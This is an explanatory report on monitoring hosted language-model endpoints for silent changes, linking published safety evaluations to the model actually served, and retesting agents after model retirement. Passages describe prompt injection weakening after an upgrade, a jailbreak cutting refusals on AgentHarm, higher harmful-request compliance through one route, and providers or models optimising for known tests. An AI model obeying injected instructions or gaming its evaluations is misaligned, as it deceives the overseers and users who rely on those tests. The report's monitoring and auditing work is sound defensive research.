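The test of the method's accuracy used models that were known to have changed. These were 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 58 for each model. Some versions had between 1 and 512 steps of further training, others had weights removed, and the rest had random noise added.

The researchers compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One checks the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, model equality testing, compares longer pieces of text. Each method is scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices at the time, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

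| Method | Average AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions on average. Its clearest advantage is that it costs less. It was also much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while model equality testing was reliable only when half were removed. Chauvin and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning method, which is a reason for some caution, but they have published their code.

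The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting enough evidence of a change can take up to a day with windows of 24 samples.

### Changes at live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in the table means one endpoint monitored for a year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
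|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect those models to be more stable, but the high share partly reflects which endpoints they could monitor. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter (23 per cent) returned log probabilities, and many of those served open-weight models.

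The table allows a rough correction if we assume that the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure all served closed models and the rest served open-weight ones, which fits the split of 3 and 34 changes. Open-weight models then account for 74 per cent of the monitoring time and 92 per cent of the changes. If both groups had changed at the same rate, the closed models would have had about ten changes instead of three. So the choice of endpoints explains much of the 92 per cent figure, but probably not all of it.

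The rest may have more to do with the hosts than with open weights. Hosts can choose their own software and numerical precision, and their rates of change varied widely. A closed model may also be more stable at one seller than another. Azure's GPT-4o endpoint changed once between June and December 2025, while a dated GPT-4o snapshot at OpenAI did not change.

OpenAI's record is encouraging for operators who use its snapshots, but it covers only 6.9 endpoint-years. If the true rate were 0.4 changes per endpoint-year, there would still be a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. The study did not include Anthropic among its ten providers, so it has no rate for Claude.

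No provider confirmed any of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues asked about. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate changes may be closer to 35.

### Tests that use only text

If a provider does not return log probabilities, an operator can compare the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 completions of each from both a reference model and the endpoint. They then counted the positions at which two completions of the same prompt matched, and combined the averages:

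distance = similarity within reference + similarity within endpoint − 2 × similarity between them

Suppose two completions from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 14, and a reference completion and an endpoint completion match at 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the completions between the two sets gives a p-value, as in log-probability tracking.

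In simulations, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The company did not see the results before publication.

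The reference can also be the same endpoint at an earlier date, so this test works for closed models such as Claude. If the physiotherapy practice used Opus 5.5, a check of this size would cost about $0.26, or $13 a year if run weekly. The high cost of older methods therefore mainly affects those who monitor many services. Hourly model equality testing of all 189 endpoints in the first study would cost about $27,600 a year. The practice's weekly check might still miss small changes.

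In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues made text-only monitoring more sensitive by using "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely token, an ordinary prompt always produces the same first token, but a border input sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

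The method uses five border inputs, which are prompts where the model is about equally likely to give either of two answers. It samples each one 50 times at the start and 3 times at every later check. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an even split produces them a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, all five would produce them by chance only about once in a thousand checks. On altered models, the method achieved an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for model equality testing at the same cost.

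Searches found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 live endpoints, depending on the method. In an earlier trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. This is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. However, the trial was short and used different endpoints and a different alarm threshold.

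One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. The match supports the method, but it also shows that a detected change may have been publicly announced.

The method requires the first token the model generates. It did not work on two Amazon endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer and so includes that token. Operators may have the same problem with closed models that hide their reasoning, unless they can turn reasoning off.

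### When only some requests go to another model

A change is harder to detect if it affects only some requests. The routing fault in Claude's servers affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. An operator sending one test request an hour would have reached a faulty server about once every five days, and one unusual answer would hardly have changed a daily average.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, try to estimate how many requests go to a substitute. They ask the endpoint for random numbers, because each model has its own biases when it produces them. A classifier, trained on answers from trusted endpoints, then identifies answers that look unusual for the advertised model. The estimated share of diverted requests is

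share = (f − h) / (s − h)

where f is the proportion of unusual answers from the endpoint being tested, h is the proportion from an honest endpoint, and s is the proportion from the substitute. If these were 20, 5 and 55 per cent (invented figures), the estimate would be 0.15 / 0.50, or 30 per cent.

With 80 requests, Zhang and colleagues detected a 30 per cent diversion 85 per cent of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. They excluded 54 of the 272 model pairs because the models were too hard to tell apart. In a separate analysis, detecting a 10 per cent diversion took about 32 requests, and a 5 per cent diversion about 64. If that pattern continued, detecting a fault that affected 0.8 per cent of requests would take about 400.

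Hosts can also produce different outputs from the same model without substituting another one. Zhang and colleagues could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs offering the same open-weight model, because the hosts ran it with different numerical precision and software. If the letting agency moved its agent to another host, it would need to repeat its tests even though the model had the same name.

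*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these legitimate differences from substitution. Honest hosts choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, which tend to shift all the answers together. The method adjusts for that shift, then counts individual answers the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. An adapted version of model equality testing detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions in the main comparison.

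The method requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check Claude or GPT-6. It can also fail to detect substitution by a closely related model. In one setting, it never detected an older Qwen model that replaced a tenth of a newer one's answers. When the older model replaced a quarter of the answers, the method detected it only 7 per cent of the time.

Resellers are a particular concern because an operator may not know where a reseller gets its models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to several resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheaper test that combines the results from several prompts into one verdict. To identify a substitute, the auditor also needs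 access to trusted endpoints that serve the candidate models.

### What an alarm means for an agent

A detector can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether the agent is now less safe. A new safety measure and a serious fault could produce the same alarm. A change can also be harmless. At Chutes, the tokens returned by one endpoint changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software turns the model's output into text.

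A large change in a model's output text does not reliably indicate a change in performance. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on programming tasks (R² = 0.392). Sometimes the distance was large because both versions did badly but made different mistakes. None of these studies tested whether an agent still followed its operator's written rules.

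An operator who sends only the letter "x" would also miss many of the changes described earlier:

- Anthropic adds a system prompt only when a request includes tools, so a change to that prompt would not affect a test request without them.
- A stricter cybersecurity classifier would probably not react to a single letter, and nor would the limits that Anthropic first placed on Fable 5, which applied only to certain AI research.
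- The fix to GPT-6 Sol's image encoding might have had no effect on a text-only request.
- The faults in Claude Code were in the harness, which a direct API request bypasses.

An operator could cover some of these gaps by including the agent's real tools and instructions in the test request, but the request would cost more. Passing a model equality test applies only to the samples the auditor compared, according to *Real Money, Fake Models*.

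Providers can make monitoring harder, whether or not they intend to. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. A provider could also recognise the test requests and give them consistent answers, although Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the terms of six of nine providers may discourage independent testing.

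A detector mainly helps a small operator decide when to retest the agent's behaviour. Judging 200 results takes most of a working day, so monthly testing would take nearly twelve days a year. At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, an operator who retested only after an alarm would spend less than one day a year on testing. The operator would still need to run an occasional scheduled test to find changes the detector missed.

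## The Silent Updates Scorecard: linking safety evaluations to the model served

An operator who cannot afford much testing may want to rely on the tests that the provider reports in a system card. The physiotherapy practice could cite the card to a patient who asks whether the booking agent is safe. But the citation helps only if the provider tested the same system that now answers patients.

A chain of custody is a checkable link from a published evaluation to the exact system the provider now serves. In their August 2026 paper, Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine providers and found no complete chain at any of them.

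### How the Scorecard works

The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about what a provider discloses once a model is in use. They cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement, safety evaluations, repeatable outputs and outside monitoring. A provider earns 0 or 1 point on each yes-or-no question and up to 3 points on each question with a numerical answer. The maximum score is 37, or 35 for a provider without a chatbot.

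One person scored all the providers, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source, date and exact passage behind each score. When a page had changed, the researchers looked at archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the providers again. If every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched specifically for a counterexample.

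| Provider | Score | Share of applicable maximum | Terms leave room for benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | No |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | No |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | No |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% | No |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | No |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | No |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | Yes |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | Yes |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | Yes |

The mean score was 16.4. Eight of the nine providers keep a public changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) use it to describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. Two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which snapshot it uses, so an operator who tries out instructions in the chatbot may be testing a different version from the one the agent will use.

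The total score is a poor guide to whether an operator can rely on a system card. The chain of custody accounts for only three of the 37 points, and OpenAI ranked first without earning any of them.

### Where the chain breaks

| Link | What an outsider would need | Providers that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation to snapshot | A safety report that names a fixed model version which customers can request | 1 of 9 |
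| Response to evaluation | A way to confirm that a response came from the system in the report | 0 of 9 |
| Policy to model version | A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Only Anthropic names the snapshot, and only partly. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released version, but some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Such a score can be useful as an upper limit on what the released model can do if that model was among those tested, but it does not describe how the released model normally behaves.

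API responses usually name a model, but the provider's server supplies that name and outsiders cannot check it. Even an accurate name does not identify the classifiers in use. Claude Fable 5, for example, returned in July with a stricter classifier under the same name.

Linking policy revisions to model versions matters because a safety score often measures how well a model follows the provider's rules. Suppose a provider reports that a model broke its content policy in 1 per cent of tests, and then bans another type of request. The 1 per cent figure still refers to the old policy, even if the model is unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apply their policies to the whole service and don't link revisions to model versions.

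Despite these gaps, seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, and six compare a new version with earlier ones. An outsider can often learn a great deal about the model a provider tested, but cannot confirm that it is the model in use.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives safety scores for several variants, including the main ones, `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers, however, request dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card does not match these snapshots to the variants, so an auditor who wants to know how often the August snapshot produces unsafe answers cannot tell which scores apply. Given its date, the snapshot is probably close to something OpenAI tested, but that is an inference.

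The auditor could try to settle this by repeating OpenAI's tests on the snapshot, but OpenAI's terms restrict testing for competing systems. Even then, the auditor would not know which version of the usage policies OpenAI used to score the original answers.

DeepSeek has offered the model name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, but its release notes record ten releases behind that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. DeepSeek published these updates, so they were not silent, but an operator who entered the name once and never read the notes would have changed models repeatedly without touching the settings. A safety evaluation that the operator cited at the start of a year would have been out of date after about two months.

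A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that requests will reach that version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google began redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` on 8 October 2026. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, but Facchini found no commitment to disclose such changes in the model's responses.

### A dated snapshot one year later

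Facchini also tested whether an audit of a dated snapshot was still accurate after a year. On 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026, Facchini had `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` set the amount to invest in a start-up. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied. Each round consisted of 5,400 requests, and both rounds used the same set of prompts.

In 2025, founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more on average than founders from other universities. In 2026, the gap was about €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed significantly (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks later, the results were close to those of September 2026.

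The 2025 results are somewhat uncertain because Facchini's software did not save the model name returned with each response. The only evidence that the responses came from the snapshot is the code that requested it. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Such a change could explain the difference between the two years, but nobody has confirmed it.

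A fund that used the 2025 audit to describe its investment agent a year later would probably have overstated the advantage of an elite education and reported a preference for French names that the model no longer showed. It would still have been right to say that the model favoured elite universities. General findings about a model may therefore stay accurate for longer than exact figures.

### The same model at different hosts

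Many operators buy a model from a cloud company or another host rather than from the company that trained it. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on four questions about what they disclose; six earned three points and Fireworks AI earned two. The hosts differ in several ways that can make a system card a poor description of the service they provide.

Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. The physiotherapy practice might find that an agent on Azure blocks more harmful messages than OpenAI's results suggest, but also blocks a patient's description of an injury.

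Hosts can also run a model at different levels of numerical precision. Storing each weight with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision of each model. It serves `gpt-oss-120b`, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

Retirement dates can also differ between the developer and the cloud service. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, whereas Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its models eleven months before the date Bedrock listed. An operator who reads only the developer's website could think a model had been retired when the agent was still using it.

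The tests in *the name is not the model*, from June 2026, suggest that the effect on safety can be large. The tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, once directly and once through OpenRouter. Eleven other language models graded the answers. By their median rating, the model complied with 57 per cent of the requests through OpenRouter and 12 per cent through Google. It refused most requests about weapons and mass harm on both routes, and nearly all the differences between routes were on requests about matters such as fraud and hacking.

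The tester then compared two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version. One complied with about 27 per cent of requests and the other with a few per cent.

The exact rates do not apply to ordinary agents, because the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible and labelled the conversation as training data. One person ran the test on a single preview model, and the route labels came from OpenRouter. But if the results are roughly right, an operator cannot assume that a refusal rate measured on one route holds on another.

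### Terms that restrict independent testing

Operators or researchers could fill some of these gaps by running independent tests, but six providers have terms that may discourage this. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products that they could apply to some kinds of testing. Abraham and Bucknall note that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns when it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025.

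The Scorecard treats an explicit ban and a broad competition clause the same way, which probably overstates the problem for a small operator. The letting agency does not sell a language model, so a clause against competing products is unlikely to stop it from testing its own agent. A university that develops models and wants to publish a comparison has more reason to worry. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, also prohibits benchmarking, so an operator has to check the host's terms as well as the developer's.

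Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. They suggest testers could qualify by disclosing their methods, notifying the provider and having no commercial purpose. That last condition might exclude the letting agency, which tests its agent as part of running a business.

### A second audit, and the limits of public documents

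*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a separate audit from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached a similar conclusion. It covered 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosts) and found no complete chain of custody in any provider's public documents. A complete chain required a versioned model in the evaluation, a version name visible through the API, and an explanation of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits an earlier safety claim. The Scorecard defines a complete chain slightly differently, with a question about content policies in place of that explanation.

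The ICML audit also included four small tests of live services. One examined replies that redirect a harmful request to something safer without refusing it, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints. A third compared languages within one service, and the last sent repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. Behaviour could differ in all four respects. The auditors could not identify the causes because no public information linked the services to a particular evaluated model.

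Both audits measure what providers disclose. A provider with a low score may still keep an exact internal record of every version it tested, so the score is not evidence of misconduct. The Scorecard also has only one rater, and Meta's API was closed to many users during part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

Public documents can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that documentation contradicted the behaviour of live services four times in checks involving 270 requests. In one case, a service exceeded its documented output limit 39 times over. A provider could therefore earn a point on the Scorecard for a feature that does not work as described.

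### Could providers close the gap?

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code that software calculates from the model's files and that changes whenever the files change. An evaluator can record the hash during a test, and an operator can later use it to request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that it is technically possible to tie an evaluation to the model served. Together AI's disclosure of numerical precision supports the same point.

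Checking a hash of the weights would be harder for models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because an operator cannot download Claude or GPT-6 to calculate the hash and would have to trust the provider's figure. The hash would also miss a new classifier or system prompt, which is why *the name is not the model* argues that the identifier should cover the whole served system. Providers could still publish a version number for each classifier and system prompt without revealing what they contain. An operator could then see that something had changed, even if it couldn't verify every detail.

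### When a change should lead to a new evaluation

Regulations often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change, but rarely define the terms precisely for changes to a running service. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
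| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or similar part | Record and disclose the change within a set period |

The component trigger would help operators most, because it does not depend on the provider deciding that a change is important. But it would not have caught Anthropic's accidental server faults in summer 2025, because nobody knew about them at first. A drift trigger might have caught them, but the routing fault initially affected less than 1% of requests.

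*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes sorting updates by purpose. New capabilities and features would lead to a comprehensive risk assessment, minor improvements would need a simpler one or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The article draws on 143 changelogs from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. It classifies 61.1 per cent of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and 4.8 per cent as mainly improving safety or security.

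This would spare providers some unnecessary work, but an update's purpose doesn't always predict its effects. Fable 5's stricter classifier improved safety but also interrupted harmless coding tasks more often, so an operator would want to know about the change.

Test-based triggers have a different weakness, because providers may optimise for the tests. A model could keep giving the expected answers to a known set of prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting outsiders keep some of them private, though they do not expect either measure to solve the problem completely. They also describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative.

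An average score can hide new failures even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose an old model fails 10 of 200 safety tests and its replacement fails 6, but 4 of those 6 are tests that the old model passed. The failure rate drops from 5 to 3 per cent, so a trigger based on the average would record an improvement, but an operator whose agent depends on one of those four cases is worse off. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, therefore compares the two versions test by test before deciding whether to release an update, block it or refer it for further review.

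Operators can make a similar comparison themselves. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests tested

An outcome means a type of action, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If the physiotherapy practice replays 200 saved messages and 10 have a different outcome, the drift is 5 per cent. Staff then need to read only those 10 to see whether the changes are improvements. The measure would miss an agent that books Tuesday instead of Thursday, because both are bookings, so *RADE* recommends checking correctness separately. It also recommends adding new test cases to the fixed set.

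Some drift is random. In the Gemini tests, two runs through OpenRouter three days apart each produced 57 acceptances out of 100, but 36 of the decisions differed between runs. The practice would first need to replay its messages twice on the old version to learn how much the outcomes vary without an update.

A model that passes these tests before an update may fail them afterwards, so they have to be run again after the update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* presents a proof and experiments showing that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update.

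### What an operator can write

A system card can help an operator choose between models, since it may show that one refuses dangerous requests more reliably than another. It is weaker support for a promise to customers. The practice should not write "Anthropic has tested our assistant", because Anthropic tested the model without the practice's instructions, tools or patients. The claim "Our assistant runs on the system that Anthropic tested" may be true, but the practice can't check it.

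If its agent used Claude Opus 4.7, the practice could truthfully write something like this, with its own dates and results:

> Our assistant requests Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's API. Anthropic reports that it tested the released version of this model. Every response we received in November listed Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, but we cannot confirm that the filters and other software around it match those in Anthropic's tests. On 3 November we tested the assistant with our own instructions, and it followed our cancellation rule in 198 of 200 cases.

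To support the third sentence, the harness has to save the model name from every response, as *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* advises. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* recommends a fuller record for researchers whose results rely on a hosted model, including a few repeatable checks of answer formats, tool calls or refusals. The practice could keep the same kind of record with its statement and rerun the checks each month.

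The wording would have to change with the supplier. An operator using GPT-5 should add that OpenAI's card does not identify the dated snapshot that produced its results. An operator that buys Claude through Amazon should name Amazon as the host and avoid implying that Anthropic's results cover Amazon's service.

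## Model retirement and what must be tested again

The physiotherapy practice's statement about Claude Opus 4.7 can be true only while Anthropic serves that model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement as no sooner than 16 April 2027, a year after its release. Once Anthropic retires the model, the practice will have to move its agent to another one, and the 198 passes out of 200 will be for a system that nobody can use.

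### How long a snapshot lasts

When a provider retires a model, it permanently stops serving that model, and every request for it then fails. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. The times in the table are counted from the date in each snapshot's name, using the dates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

| Model | Snapshot date | Notice | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
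| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 61 days | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 61 days | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 60 days | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 183 days | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 92 days | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (August version) | 6 August 2024 | 92 days | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

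Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. An operator who set up an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 in December 2026 could lose the model as early as February 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5's earliest date passed in October without an announcement, so at any time its users can count on only 60 more days of access.

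OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, which appear to be generally available models, and did not explain why. At least one user complained on the OpenAI Developer Community that the shutdown came "without required notice". The shutdown will also end the annual audits that Facchini began in September 2025, because a third round would need a GPT-4.1 snapshot that OpenAI will no longer serve.

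Google commits to less. As of June 2026, *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates, and Google promises advance notice of the exact date without saying how much. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview less than four months after releasing it. Google also recommended a preview model as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stable model, so an operator who followed the advice would have moved to a model Google could withdraw sooner.

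Cloud companies may set their own retirement schedules. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since 7 September 2026, sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. During that period, a customer who has not used the model for 15 days may lose access to it. The bookkeeper could lose access this way if her agent runs only at the end of each month. So could any operator who keeps a second model as a spare, since spares normally go unused.

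Some operators can pay to keep an old model longer. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but only through its sales team. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes an extended period for older models on Bedrock, which starts after at least three months of notice. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the extended price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. That is twice what Anthropic charged for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026.

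Operators can easily find out about a retirement. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model list that its API returns, so a harness could check it every day and send a warning. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those who buy through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

### The same safeguards with a new model

When an operator replaces a retired model, the harness, instructions and tool permissions can all stay the same. Controls that depend on a model, such as written instructions and reviewer models, need new tests, but a spending cap does not. The new model may also be better or worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email or a web page.

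In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang describes a customer's agent that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The agent resisted 94 per cent of injection tests with the old model but only 71 per cent with the new one, so its failure rate rose almost fivefold. Zang attributes this to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including those hidden in retrieved documents. The trait that makes a model follow its operator's instructions more reliably can therefore also make it follow an attacker's.

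This figure comes from a vendor and covers a single agent. Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications and benefits if customers think upgrades are risky. The article doesn't give the number of tests. The two percentages would fit a suite of only 17 cases, with 16 passes before the change and 12 after. With so few cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The explanation is plausible and the warning is sensible, but 23 points is not a reliable estimate of how much an upgrade usually lowers the pass rate.

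The customer repaired the agent by adding a classifier that screens its output, tightening the restrictions on its tools, and rewriting the system prompt for the new model. The rewritten prompt would need to be tested again at the next upgrade, and so would the classifier if it is also a hosted model.

AgentHarm, a benchmark presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, gives different models the same harmful agent tasks. According to Zang, GPT-4o mini refused 22 per cent of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 78.4 per cent. An operator who switched from the Gemini model to the OpenAI one would have lost most of those refusals without changing anything else. Adding a simple jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) cut Gemini's refusals to 3.5 per cent, so the difference between models can depend on how the request is worded. These models are now old, and the benchmark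 tests whether they refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from following a letting agency's rule about repair dates.

Default settings can also change with the model. Zang reports that Google's newer stable Gemini models leave the adjustable content filters off by default, while some others block content of medium risk and above. An operator who never chose a setting could lose a filter by changing only the model's name.

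*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compared seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote 25 programming prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, ran each three to five times, and checked the answers partly by hand. The models' database and authentication code stayed stable, but their structured output varied much more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data. When information was missing, Haiku 3.5 filled in the output anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty because of security concerns.

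An empty result may be safer than a guess, but it can still break a harness that expects a complete result. For example, if the practice's new model left a missing date of birth blank instead of guessing, the booking software might reject the whole appointment.

Chishti and colleagues used Anthropic's chat website, where they could not fix the exact model version, and tested single answers rather than an agent that uses tools. They found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and took this as a sign of an unannounced change. With three to five runs, ordinary variation could explain the result equally well. Their experiment is better evidence of differences between models on specific kinds of task than of how often replacing a model breaks an agent.

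Anthropic's newest API version also makes such comparisons noisier, because it no longer accepts a temperature setting, which operators could previously set to zero to reduce random variation. A test harness that still sends the setting gets an error, and an operator testing a new Claude model may have to repeat each case more often to get a stable result.

### Contracts and compatibility gates

Chishti and colleagues propose that operators test a new model before adopting it, as software companies do with a new version of a code library. The operator first writes a "production contract", a list of required behaviours with a measurable threshold for each. The operator then groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, runs each case several times and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares those scores with the contract. If any group falls short, someone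 has to review the change before the agent uses the new model.

Their example is a coding assistant. Its database code must pass more than 95 per cent of tests, all its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may violate the security rules.

Separate scores reveal new failures that an average can hide. Suppose the practice has 200 test cases, 50 of which involve cancellations. A new model passes 190, up from the old model's 182, but follows the cancellation rule in only 45 of the 50 cancellation cases, down from 49. If the contract requires 96 per cent on cancellations, the gate blocks the new model despite its better total.

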